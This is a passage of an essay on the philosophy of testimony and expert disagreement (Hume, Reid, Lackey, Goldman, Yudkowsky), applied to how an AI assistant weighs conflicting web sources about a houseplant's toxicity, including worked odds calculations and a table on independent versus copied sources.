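# Reputation and Argument Content in How AI Systems Weigh Testimony

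## Testimony, reputation and argument

Most of what people know about history, medicine or the news comes from what others have said or written, and this is even more true of an AI assistant. When those statements conflict, a reader can go by who made each one or by the reasons given for it. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a certain houseplant is dangerous to cats, and the assistant finds two web pages. On one, a national veterinary association lists the plant as toxic in a single line, without giving reasons. On the other, an unknown author argues at length that the listing is a mistake, because two plants share a common name, every published poisoning concerns the other plant, and chemical analyses of this one found none of the harmful compound. The assistant has to answer the user but can't test the plant itself.

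Philosophers call both pages testimony. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Testimony* (2018) applies the word to a friend's remark, a newspaper story, a stranger's directions and a doctor's diagnosis. Some philosophers define it more narrowly. C. A. J. Coady, whose 1992 book shaped the modern debate, counted a statement as testimony only if the speaker has the competence, authority or credentials to make it truly. By that definition, nobody could tell whether the unknown author's page was testimony without looking into the author. Jennifer Lackey's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets beside Coady's, also lets a communication count as testimony because its hearer reasonably takes it to convey information. That suits web pages, whose authors seldom know who or what will read them. In this broad sense, testimony is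 any statement offered as information, spoken or written, that a listener or a model might believe because somebody said it.

Reputation is what a reader knows or assumes about a source apart from the message itself: its name, type, credentials or standing. It may rest on a track record, which is how often the source's past claims in a domain proved true, but many sources have reputations even though no one has counted. Argument content is the evidence and reasoning in the message, which a reader can assess without knowing who sent it. The association's page has a reputation and almost no argument, while the other page is the reverse. The distinction is a little blurry, because an argument can contain testimony. Anyone can follow the reasoning about the shared name, but its premises (that the analyses exist and that they found nothing) are further testimony, which readers take on the author's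 word unless they look up the analyses.

### How a language model gets its information

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. The facts it learns this way and can state without consulting a document are its parametric knowledge. The parameters do not change after training, so they contain nothing about later events. Many assistants therefore add retrieval, in which software runs a search and places the text of the pages it finds into the model's context, the text from which the model composes its reply. The context also includes the user's messages. In a help page titled *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses*, the AI company Anthropic warns users of its assistant Claude that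 the training may be out of date and that an answer drawn from a web search depends on the quality of the pages it uses.

A knowledge conflict is a contradiction between what a model learned in training (its parametric knowledge) and the text it is given, or within either one. New information is a common cause, according to *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), because the world changes after training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) sets out a standard division into three kinds. In a context-memory conflict, a document or message contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, as when most of the training text described a plant as toxic but a retrieved page describes it as safe. In an inter-context conflict, the supplied texts contradict each other. In an intra-memory conflict, the parametric knowledge is itself inconsistent, so the model answers "toxic" to one wording of the question and "safe" to another.

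The houseplant case is an inter-context conflict, whereas most earlier work looked at conflicts between context and memory. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) describes a test set of 5,781 inter-context examples, sorted into misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity conflicts. Seven models resolved them poorly and consistently favoured whichever evidence came earlier in the text. Any sensible norm for weighing testimony would ignore this order, because it is neither reputation nor argument. Some inter-context conflicts can be resolved without judging which source to trust, since two pages that give a city's population in different years can both be right. The houseplant pages can't both be right, so resolving their conflict requires deciding what would entitle a reader to believe either of them.

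### Reductionism

The debate goes back to two eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers, David Hume and Thomas Reid. Hume gave a rule for weighing a report against the prior improbability of what it reports. He also held that trust in witnesses comes only from "our observation of the veracity of human testimony" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*), meaning that people believe reports because they have seen earlier ones turn out to be true. His successors are called reductionists because they hold that the justification for believing a speaker reduces to perception (hearing what the speaker said), memory (of past reports) and inference.

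The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states their condition exactly. A hearer has justification for believing a speaker if and only if two things hold:

- the hearer has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons don't themselves rest, in the end, on testimony;
- the hearer has no undefeated defeater.

A defeater is a reason to think that testimony is false or unreliable, and it is undefeated if nothing else the hearer has learned cancels it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguish psychological defeaters, which are beliefs or doubts the hearer has, from normative defeaters, which are beliefs or doubts the hearer ought to have given the evidence. If the second page's author turned out to sell the plant, a reader who learned this would have a normative defeater even if they felt no doubt.

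Reductionists demand positive reasons for believing testimony mainly because they worry about gullibility. Without this demand, they argue, a person could justifiably believe a random blogger simply because they had not yet found a reason to doubt the blogger.

Reductionists disagree over what the positive reasons have to be about. Global reductionists ask for reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. For example, a friend says he has a puppy, and most of what people say is true, so he probably has a puppy. But the premise that most of what people say is true is hard to support without relying on more testimony. To confirm that Alice spoke truly I may need Bill's word, and to confirm that Bill is trustworthy I may need Carly's, and so on until the chain either loops back to Alice or never ends. Coady showed that Hume's argument is circular in this way, because at several points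 the "observation" that was meant to support testimony turns out to be other people's reports. Checking claims personally doesn't solve the problem, since no one has the time or equipment to verify a fair sample of history, medicine and biology.

James Van Cleve replies, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that what matters is the share of checks that came out well, not the tiny share of our testimonial beliefs that we have checked. Over a lifetime, thousands of checks come out well, as when we find the Grand Canyon, the beer in the fridge or the restroom down the hall where we were told it would be. Tomoji Shogenji adds that we make many checks without trying. Whenever an expectation that rests partly on testimony comes true, it slightly supports the general reliability of testimony, and this support accumulates.

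I think these replies would seriously weaken the charge of circularity if testimony were all of one kind. Elizabeth Fricker, herself a reductionist, objects that it isn't. People are very reliable about which music they like and much less so about politics, so an overall rate of truth-telling is little guide to whether any particular statement is true. Van Cleve's list illustrates the problem, because a good record on fridges and restrooms is weak evidence of reliability about toxicology.

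Fricker and other local reductionists therefore ask only for reasons to think that a particular speaker is reliable on a particular occasion. If a friend has announced several pets over the years and a hearer has seen each one in his flat, the hearer can judge his reliability about pets without relying on anyone else's word. This avoids circularity and requires no theory of testimony in general. But the requirement starts to exclude ordinary cases of learning. A three-year-old hasn't lived long enough to confirm that her parents usually tell the truth, yet she seems to learn from them all day. A traveller in a new country who asks a passer-by for directions to the hotel seems entitled to follow them, despite knowing nothing about the passer-by.

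Tim Kenyon replies to the traveller's case by arguing that the setting provides information even when the listener knows nothing about the speaker. A passer-by, for instance, has little to gain from misdirecting a tourist. That is plausible, but it also weakens the standard for accepting testimony. A blog post has a setting too, so a broad enough reading of "context" would justify trusting the random blogger after all.

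Small children's trust in testimony is harder to justify. Van Cleve accepts that it has a practical justification but no epistemic one. Shogenji thinks children have more evidence than it appears, because the experience that lets them work out what words mean is also experience of people using them truthfully. There is some experimental support for crediting children with evidence. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, reviews studies in which preschoolers watched two informants name familiar objects and afterwards preferred the accurate one for new names. But a child can prefer the better of two informants without having grounds to believe either, and the studies can't address a child's first beliefs from testimony, which formed before the child had any record of informants' accuracy.

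### Non-reductionism

Reid argued that if trust came from experience, it would grow with experience, but it is in fact strongest in childhood and becomes more limited with experience. Non-reductionists, also called anti-reductionists, accordingly don't require a hearer to have positive reasons for believing what a speaker says. They hold that the hearer is justified in believing it as long as the hearer has no undefeated defeater. This justification is a presumption that evidence can overturn.

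Besides accounting for the child and the traveller, the view draws support from a comparison with perception. People believe there is a chair in the room without first proving that their eyes are reliable, which suggests that they may also believe a speaker without first proving that the speaker is reliable. One objection is that a speaker, unlike a chair, can lie. Defenders of the comparison reply that people can also deceive our senses, by planting fake objects. But Reid himself granted that believing a person involves relying on an authority in a way that seeing does not.

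The standing objection is again gullibility, and Lackey's version is the best known. Sam, an ordinary adult, sees an alien drop a book in a forest. It looks like a diary in English, and from its first page he comes to believe that tigers ate some of the aliens during their exploration of Earth. He has no evidence for or against the diary. Deceit may be normal among these aliens, their "English" may reverse the meaning of negation, and the book may be science fiction. Lackey finds it plainly irrational for Sam to believe the diary, and if she is right, the absence of defeaters isn't enough to justify believing testimony.

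A non-reductionist can simply deny the intuition. Perrine, in *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony*, offers a better reply: Sam does have a defeater. As an adult, he knows many ways in which testimony goes wrong. His experience with human authors lets him dismiss the stranger possibilities, but he knows that this author isn't human, so he ought to be in doubt. Perrine supports this reply with two variations on the case. If Sam finds the book without seeing who dropped it, and nothing in it reveals that its author isn't human, he can know what it reports. He can also know it if he is four years old, since he has never learned how testimony fails. Perrine therefore avoids conceding the point to the reductionists, because the missing evidence about aliens defeats Sam's belief only in combination with an adult's background knowledge.

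This saves the view but brings it closer to reductionism. Perrine and a reductionist would both advise an experienced adult not to believe a truly unfamiliar kind of source yet. Fricker charged non-reductionists with excusing hearers from watching for signs of untrustworthiness, but Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson answered that a non-reductionist can require such monitoring too, which narrows the gap further. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the remaining dispute may, at first glance, be only about the label.

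A more principled challenge is that if evidence of a speaker's unreliability destroys justification, having no evidence of reliability should destroy it too. One reply comes from the law of fraud. Courts let plaintiffs claim that they relied justifiably on a fraudster even if they had no particular reason to trust the fraudster, but not if they ignored warning signs.

### Hybrid views

Croce (2022), in *On testimonial knowledge and its functions*, describes the problem with both camps as a dilemma. Requiring non-testimonial evidence makes knowledge from testimony too hard to get, and waiving the requirement makes it too easy. Hybrid views are meant to apply the requirement only where it belongs. Fricker has defended a version in which adults need positive reasons and young children need only the absence of defeaters.

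Lackey's own version sets a condition for each party. The hearer needs some non-testimonial reasons, but only enough to make relying on the speaker not irrational, and the speaker must in fact be a reliable reporter. The reader of the alien diary fails the hearer's condition, while a small child can perhaps meet it because it demands so little. The speaker's condition faces a different objection. Suppose Rebecca says that one motorway is jammed and Umar says that another is clear. Rebecca is reliable, Umar isn't, and you have no way of telling. David Barnett used this case against views that rest justification on the speaker's actual reliability, since it seems odd that you could justifiably believe one and not the other. The case bears on Lackey's condition too. It also raises a practical problem, because a reader choosing between two web pages can't act on a condition they can't detect.

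John Greco divides cases by the purpose of the exchange. A detective questioning a witness, or a recruiter hearing a candidate describe past jobs, is deciding whether to let new information into a community, and that gatekeeping calls for evidence. A teacher telling pupils that France is in Europe, or a parent telling a child that there is milk in the fridge, is distributing information the community already has, which the listener may simply accept. Croce objects that the classification depends on where the community's boundary is drawn. The witness is distributing information if he and the detective count as residents of one city, and the geography lesson becomes gatekeeping if the teacher counts as an outsider to the class.

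### An assistant and a page from an unknown source

If the assistant has only the unknown author's page, and no association contradicts it, a global reductionist would have the assistant give the page as much credence as the track record of web pages in general supports. A local reductionist would have it wait for evidence in favor of this page in particular. A non-reductionist would let it accept the page provisionally while watching for warning signs, and Lackey would first want some modest indication that the page is reliable. Greco's test gives no clear answer, because an assistant that reads a page for a user takes in information and passes it on in the same reply.

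Developers have to pick a default, whatever philosophers conclude. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, covers search results, documents and the output of software tools. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites. It should treat any instructions inside such material as information, not commands. The rule for tools resembles a presumptive right, though a well-established tool has already earned its reputation. The rule for websites covers those with a bad reputation. A page with no reputation falls between the two examples, and there Anthropic asks for good judgement. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) found that a sample of 299 American users endorsed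 the norm that a model should revise its answer more for a reliable source, though 13 models performed near chance at doing so.

The philosophical dispute is chiefly about testimony that nobody has contradicted, so the defaults matter much less once the veterinary association is back in the example. Each page is then a reason to think the other false, and this defeater removes the presumption in favour of either page until something defeats it in turn. Even a non-reductionist must then look for positive reasons in the reputations or the argument, or, where both sources are experts, in whatever a layperson can use to choose between them.

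The theories also fit language models awkwardly, because they were made for hearers who can check for themselves what they are told. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) describes text-trained models as inheriting the products of human looking, measuring and correcting, while usually taking no part in those practices when they produce a new answer. This makes the reductionist condition, applied strictly, nearly impossible for a model to meet. Its reasons for trusting the veterinary association come from what people have written about veterinary associations, which is also testimony. Training doesn't supply the missing checks, because predicting text correctly is a direct test of what people write but only an indirect test of whether it is true. A reductionist could either relax the ban on reasons that rest on testimony or say of models what Van Cleve says of children, that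 relying on their sources is useful but not epistemically justified.

Non-reductionists have no such ban to relax, but given Perrine's reply, they can't treat a model like the four-year-old. Its training text is full of hoaxes, retractions and fake websites. Like a well-read adult, it has plenty of information about how testimony goes wrong, but it may have less first-hand checking to draw on than the child.

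The contrast has limits, and Reynolds treats the purely text-based system as a limiting case. Retrieval gives a system access to current records, though these are mostly more testimony. Images add a perceptual source of information, and a model that can run code can test a program or redo a calculation without taking anyone's word for the result. Some developers also train models against unit tests or proof checkers, which test whether an answer is right. This training corrects a model only on what the checker covers, and only while the checker runs. For example, a model trained this way on arithmetic still cannot know whether a figure published today is accurate.

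These routes favour argument content over reputation, up to a point. An assistant can check for itself whether the unknown author's conclusion follows and whether any calculations in the argument are correct. It can't examine the plant, so to learn whether the chemical analyses found what the author reports, it has to retrieve the papers. Those papers are also testimony, from chemists with reputations of their own.

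## Two experts disagree before a layperson

If those chemists disagree, the assistant has a problem that the epistemologist Alvin Goldman analyzed for human readers. In *Experts* (2001), he imagined a novice who hears two self-declared experts give incompatible answers and can't become an expert before having to choose. John Hardwig had described a layperson's trust in experts as blind. Goldman asked whether the novice could instead have good reasons to trust one speaker more than the other.

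Scientists who judge each other have an easier task, because they can use what they already believe about the subject. Philip Kitcher calls this calibration. A chemist compares her colleagues' claims with her own opinions, then relies on the colleagues whose claims match to judge chemists whose work she doesn't know. A novice has no opinions about the field, or none he trusts enough to use, so he can't make the first comparison.

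Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds far more true beliefs about a field than most people do and has the skills to answer new questions in it. A person can have the reputation of an expert without being one, and a novice can usually see the reputation but has to infer the expertise.

### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things that could give the novice a reason to prefer one expert:

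- the arguments each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's;
- the agreement of other experts with one side;
- appraisals by people who judge expertise, including the credentials they award;
- interests and biases that could distort an expert's view;
- each expert's track record.

Many statements in an expert's argument are esoteric, meaning a novice can't tell from his own knowledge whether they are true. Others are exoteric, meaning anyone can check them. In the houseplant dispute, anyone can check that two plants share a common name, but it takes a chemist to say whether a given test would have detected the harmful compound. A novice has direct argumentative justification for a conclusion when he is justified in believing the premises and in believing that they support it. If the important premises are esoteric and the rival expert denies them, the novice will rarely have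 this kind of justification.

Indirect argumentative justification comes from how the experts argue. Suppose one expert rebuts every piece of evidence her rival offers, while the rival never rebuts hers. Goldman thinks that the novice, even if he can't tell whether the rebuttals are any good, may infer that she probably knows more about the subject and that her conclusion is therefore more likely to be true. Her argument then serves as evidence about her, much as a reputation does. Goldman also gives a little weight to quick, fluent replies, but warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing the subject.

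Grundmann, in *Experts*, a later chapter that shares its main title with Goldman's paper, gives this kind of evidence almost no weight. A quack can score as well as a scientist if the novice counts every rebuttal, and counting only the good ones takes expertise he lacks. Grundmann's example is a German television debate of January 2019 about whether nitrogen oxides harm people at concentrations below the legal limit. Dieter Köhler, a lung specialist, argued that if they did, regular smokers would die within months, because they inhale vastly higher concentrations. He was quick and had common sense on his side, while the epidemiologist opposite him argued awkwardly and cited numbers and studies. Both were professors, and the audience didn't know what to think. According to Grundmann, a quick look at Wikipedia would have shown that Köhler had never done research on nitrogen oxides, that his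 opponent had, and that most scientists in the field agreed with the opponent. The case shows that the expert who performs better in a debate can have the weaker standing in the field. But Grundmann uses standing and agreement among scientists to decide who was right, so the case can't also show that they are better guides than performance.

Evidence about an expert's interests is often the easiest to find. Mark Friedberg and colleagues (1999), whom Goldman cites, compared published economic analyses of new cancer drugs. They found that 38% of the analyses sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs. Still, a reader can learn little from the absence of criticism in a company-sponsored study, whereas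 an unfavourable conclusion there would be striking. A bias shared by a whole discipline is harder for a novice to notice, because the other experts he might consult have it too.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, although they seem to require knowledge he lacks, since he can't count an expert's past successes without knowing which of her answers were true. Goldman answers that a statement can be esoteric (only experts can check it) at one time and exoteric (novices can check it too) at another. In 2000, hardly anyone could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that she has some way of knowing that other people lack. Similarly, an owner who has no idea how to fix an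 air conditioner can feel whether a repaired one cools the room. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one effective medicine out of tens of thousands.

A few verified experts can then vouch for many others, as when the astronomer trains students or assesses colleagues. But the method has limited use. A juror can't collect the witnesses' track records. Grundmann adds that history, mathematics and philosophy don't make predictions of this kind, and that many scientific predictions come true only in laboratories, where laypeople can't read the results.

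### What a track record is worth

If a novice knows how often each source has been right, he can calculate how likely each answer is. Suppose he thinks both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely before he hears from anyone. Then a source that is right 90% of the time says yes, and another that is right 70% of the time says no. Assume that their errors are independent and that each source is equally accurate whichever answer is true.

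Suppose a source that is right 90% of the time says yes and a source that is right 70% of the time says no. The first is nine times as likely to say yes when the answer is yes as when it is no (0.9/0.1 = 9). The second is about 2.33 times as likely to say no when the answer is no as when it is yes (0.7/0.3 = 7/3). Dividing 9 by 7/3 gives odds of 27 to 7 in favour of yes, so the 90% source is right with probability 27/34, or about 0.79.

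Each additional independent 70% source that says no divides the odds by 7/3. Three of them reduce the odds to 9 × (3/7)³ = 243/343 and the probability to 0.41, so three mediocre sources together slightly outweigh one good one. If the three merely copy one another, however, their answers reflect only one judgement, and the probability returns to 0.79.

| Sources that say no | Odds for yes | Probability that the 90% source is right |
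|---|---|---|
| One 70% source | 3.86 | 0.79 |
| Two independent 70% sources | 1.65 | 0.62 |
| Three independent 70% sources | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Three 70% sources, two of which copy the other half of the time | 2.26 | 0.69 |
| Three 70% sources that copy one another | 3.86 | 0.79 |

Very little copying is enough to change the verdict. If two of the three repeat the third's answer one time in ten and otherwise judge for themselves, the probability returns to about 0.50.

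The other assumptions also matter. Suppose that most of the plants people ask about are toxic, and that a veterinary association lists every doubtful plant as toxic. It could be right 90% of the time and still be wrong about nearly every safe plant, so its listing of this plant would be little evidence that the plant is toxic. Track records are also often short. If "90%" means nine right answers out of ten and "70%" means seven out of ten, Laplace's rule, a common correction that adds one right and one wrong answer to each record, lowers the rates to 83% and 67%. The probability that the better source is right then drops from 0.79 to 0.71.

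### Counting heads

In his argument about agreement, Goldman generalizes the point about copying. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing one follower or a thousand, even though each follower is as reliable as the guru.

The proof compares two likelihood ratios. Let H be the claim, X the fact that the first expert believes it, and Y the fact that the second does. By the ordinary rules of probability:

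P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first bracket is what the novice gets from X alone, and the second is what Y adds. A blind follower agrees with X whether or not H is true, so both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, the bracket equals 1, and Y adds nothing. The bracket also equals 1 if the follower agrees with X only 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

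A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. He might have reached the claim by a separate route, such as his own experiment, or he might have checked the first expert's reasons and been ready to object if he found a fault. Goldman therefore doesn't require full independence, and he thinks a layperson can often presume some independence among scientists because they criticise one another. When experts are divided, though, the larger camp may be less reliable or less independent. Goldman says he wouldn't side with creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists.

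John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about how two experts are connected may presume that they are independent. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field so often take their views from the same third party. Wright distinguishes two kinds of independence between experts, deciding autonomously and having different perspectives. Either makes a mistaken consensus less likely by allowing more varied criticism. But autonomy isn't probabilistic independence, since two chemists who never confer can still make the same mistake if they learned the same faulty method.

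David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, objects to Goldman's principle and defends going by the numbers, with qualifications. (He is not the C. A. J. Coady who defined testimony by the speaker's credentials.) Alves and Posselt give a full account of the objection in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. Coady argues that Goldman treats the probabilities as fixed, when they measure how strongly it is rational to believe something on the evidence so far, and so can change when a follower speaks. Suppose that a meteorologist forecasts a cold day, and that sensible people who know her past forecasts believe her. Even if they would forecast the weather poorly themselves, they may be good at judging meteorologists, so their agreement is evidence that she is reliable and therefore that the day will be cold.

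Coady is right that a pure follower can add evidence, but the formula still holds. For example, a listener may think a forecaster is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or 50% of the time. If the question is again yes-or-no with even odds, her word alone makes the forecast 0.70 probable. A neighbour knows nothing about weather but has watched her for years, and he would adopt her forecast with probability 0.8 if her hit rate were 90% and 0.2 if it were 50%. Once the listener learns that he has adopted it, the probability rises to 0.82. This meets Goldman's condition, because for this listener the neighbour's agreement is more likely if the forecast is true (0.59) than if it is false (0.30). If the listener already knew the forecaster's hit rate, the neighbour's agreement would add nothing. Copying by the 70% sources in the table therefore adds no evidence, because their rates are known.

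*What to Believe Now* (Alexandra, 2014), a review of Coady's book of that title, applies the objection to climate science. Even if most climate scientists merely repeated the conclusions of a few colleagues, they would make an informed choice about whom to repeat, so a layperson would have reason to side with them. Alexandra is less convinced when Coady extends the defence to rumours. Workplace rumours do tend to be accurate, because the people who pass them on care about the truth and know who is reliable. But the blood libel, the false accusation of ritual murder against Jews, spread through medieval Europe because it suited what its hearers already believed. Followers can also be relying on a choice someone else made. If a thousand people follow the forecaster because she is on television, their trust is no more evidence of her reliability than the broadcaster's decision to hire her.

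### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Linda Zagzebski, adapting Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, holds that when a novice trusts an expert, the expert's belief gives him a preemptive reason, one that replaces his own reasons. He still has those reasons but doesn't weigh them against the expert's belief, just as a driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without considering how late she is. This is justified if he judges conscientiously that he is more likely to reach the truth by believing the expert than by working it out himself.

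The main argument for this view is about track records. Raz imagines someone who makes up his own mind first and then gives an authority's opinion some extra weight. His error rate falls to the authority's where he ends up agreeing with it but stays as high as before where he still overrules it, so he would do better never to overrule it. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one otherwise. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to match the frequencies, which makes them right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

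Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects the replacement view and regards experts as advisers, whose testimony is evidence to weigh with everything else. Zagzebski grants that a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour may lose her authority. Lackey objects that a patient can only recognize the advice as absurd by comparing it with his other beliefs, which is the weighing he was supposed to have given up. Worse, members of a cult may judge, as conscientiously as they can, that their leader is the best guide to the truth, and the replacement view would then make their beliefs rational. The view also fails in the case Goldman raised, where two authorities contradict each other. The novice can't let both replace his reasons, so he has to weigh their testimony to choose between them.

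Lackey also denies that the track-record argument supports replacement. A hearer who weighs the expert's word so heavily that it always wins will have the same record as one who replaces his own reasons with it. A hearer who follows the expert except when he knows the expert is wrong will do better than both. The odds calculation supports her. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time says yes, and the novice has an independent hunch, right 60% of the time, that the answer is no. The odds that the expert is right are 9 divided by 1.5, or 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86, so the novice should still side with the expert. Raz's hearer goes wrong only because he gives the expert too little weight.

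Grundmann's better argument for deference is that an expert usually knows the layperson's reasons and has already allowed for them. The layperson's hunch is then not independent evidence, and weighing it again would count it twice. Once he has the expert's verdict, his own reasons add no further evidence about the answer (the verdict "screens off" those reasons). This argument applies only to reasons the expert has considered. If she never heard a relevant fact, such as a patient's allergy, Lackey's adviser model clearly gives better guidance.

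Lackey hopes the adviser model will also make experts easier to identify. Even if a novice can't tell who is more reliable, he can tell who explains clearly, listens well and answers questions. These are good qualities in a hospital's ethics consultant, but similar ones helped Köhler on television. A novice who wants to know whether a plant will poison his cat needs reliability, which Lackey herself treats as one requirement among several.

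### Whether a novice can solve the problem

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that Goldman's criteria can't lead the novices who most need them to the truth. These are novices who are really at a loss or who already trust the wrong side. They can't use the criteria, he argues, because in a lasting dispute applying each one becomes a question for experts. Levy accepts that the criteria are the right ones and that people already use them.

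His main example is climate change. A layperson can easily find out that climate scientists overwhelmingly agree. Dissenters reply that the agreement is groupthink, so the layperson must judge whether the scientists depend on one another too much. All scientists rely heavily on colleagues, and the right amount of reliance varies by field, so only someone who knows the field can judge whether it is excessive. Credentials don't settle the dispute either, since the dissenters recruited Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. When critics point to the dissenters' industry money, the dissenters point to the scientists' grants.

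Track records are little better as a guide to which expert to trust. If new brake pads work, the customer learns that the mechanic can fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Experts themselves sometimes disagree about what the record shows. Researchers have linked the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in rich countries, yet other evidence suggests that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions.

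Levy compares the novice with an epistemic trespasser, an expert who passes judgement on a field outside her own. If a virologist's opinion on the economics of lockdowns is suspect, a novice's opinion on which economist to believe must be at least as suspect. He says people really use the criteria to extend the trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities comes to trust the people they give degrees to, and someone who trusts different institutions comes, just as sensibly, to trust different experts. Neither needs to be taught how to check credentials. Levy would rather change the environment, for example by giving reliable news sources a wider reach, than keep advising novices. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, likewise argues that the public isn't equipped to judge between experts.

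One reply is that Levy's examples are unusual. He says that disputes tend not to last where a track record is easy to read, so the disputes that remain are the ones in which the criteria failed. Most disagreements a novice meets are not like this. For example, no industry pays to create doubt about which houseplants are toxic, and a reader who trusts a toxicologist over an anonymous blogger will probably do well.

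Goldman's account of track records also partly answers the claim that novices only extend trust they already have. A person who has seen eclipses happen when astronomers predicted has some evidence for astronomy that doesn't depend on anyone's word, and can extend trust from there. This helps much less with fields whose successes laypeople can't observe.

Grundmann proposes a two-step procedure. The layperson first takes membership of the scientific community as a sign of minimal expertise, because science, when it works properly, selects for training, open competition and critical thinking. He then follows the consensus among its members. He should stop if he learns that the selection has broken down, as it did in Soviet biology under Lysenko. This advice is sensible and gives the right result in the nitrogen oxide case. But the procedure begins, as Grundmann says, with trust in science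 as an institution, so it doesn't help a person who lacks that trust, and Levy could accept it as a description of trusting well.

Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, question the assumption that novices are all alike. They compare Goldman's list with the psychologist Hugo Mercier's review of how people assess messages, and find close parallels. People check a message against what they already believe, evaluate its arguments, and consider the source's past performance and access to the facts, as well as whether a majority agrees. That supports Levy's claim that people don't need to be taught the criteria. But if novices differ in how well they assess content and sources, there is no single answer to whether they can choose well.

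### A reader that is expert on some questions

Goldman's novice knows he is a novice, but it is less clear whether an AI assistant is one. A language model's training may have covered more toxicology than most vets know, but nothing about a paper published last month. It can produce a fluent answer in either case. Before applying any of these methods, it would have to judge whether it is a novice on the question, and that judgement can also be wrong.

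When an assistant knows a subject well, it can judge a source the way Kitcher's scientists do. If it is unsure about one claim on a web page but knows enough to check twenty others, it can decide how far to trust the page by how many of those are right. Human novices don't know enough to do this. But the assistant is checking against its own beliefs, so a source that shares its mistakes will look more reliable than one that corrects them.

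A model that is good at chemistry may rely too much on that general skill and wrongly overrule a specialist on plant toxins. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that people with relevant skills can justifiably judge matters outside their field more often than most philosophers have recognised, but only if they also have a refined sense of how and to whom they should defer. For an assistant, this would mean seriously considering where specialists agree and disagree before relying on its own assessment of the evidence.

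When the assistant is a novice on a question, it should give indirect argumentative justification even less weight than a television audience should. Goldman's inference depends on rebuttals being hard to produce without knowledge. Anyone can now get a language model to write them, so a page with a reply to every objection is weaker evidence of expertise than it was in 2001. A track record would be more useful, but retrieved pages rarely come with one, so somebody has to compile it, perhaps with an algorithm that estimates reliability from past answers.

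An assistant is most vulnerable to error when it counts how many sources agree, and this is also where it could do most to improve its judgment. A search may return ten pages that call the houseplant toxic, all copied from the veterinary association's list. If the assistant treats them as ten independent sources, it will be far too confident. It can search for shared wording and citations much faster than a person could, and where it finds them it should count the pages roughly as one source. Coady's point still allows the copies some weight if the people who made them had reason to know that the association is careful, but this doesn't apply to an automated site that copies everything.

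The assistant is also an expert, or looks like one, to the user. Lackey describes an oncologist who relies only on a colleague's word, without having seen the test results, when she tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. The diagnosis is correct, and she may know that it is, but she can't answer his questions about it, and Lackey concludes that she shouldn't flatly assert it. An assistant that repeats the association's one-line listing is in the same position. It can tell the user that the association lists the plant as toxic without giving reasons, since that is about all it has learned.

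## An expert's assertion and a stranger's argument

Suppose a reader has worked through the unknown author's page about the houseplant and found no fault in it, but the veterinary association still lists the plant as toxic. Eliezer Yudkowsky's widely read blog post *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) argues that the association's standing should now hardly count if the reader knows the full argument and is able to judge it.

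Yudkowsky imagines a listener called Arthur. Barry, a famous geologist, makes a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons, and Arthur thinks it 90% likely to be true. Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record, makes an equally surprising claim about rocks, also without reasons, and Arthur gives it 10%. Arthur then hears two claims about physics. David explains his in detail, with references. Ernie's explanation depends on several leaps of faith, though he insists it is the best he could give anyone. Arthur gives David's claim 90% and Ernie's 10%.

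The two pairs look alike until Arthur learns what he was missing. Barry and Charles make full technical cases that are equally good, and the references check out, so Barry should keep at most a small lead over Charles. David and Ernie turn out to have the same credentials (both are physicists, or both are clowns), but David should still keep nearly all of his lead over Ernie.

### Why the order matters

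To explain why two equally strong pieces of evidence combine so differently, Yudkowsky uses the example of a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery for 90% of the time it is on. If Arthur knows only that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9%. If he knows that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%. Learning that it is also night doesn't change this, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler, which therefore "screens off" the night.

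He puts argument and authority in a similar chain:

truth → quality of the arguments → expert's belief

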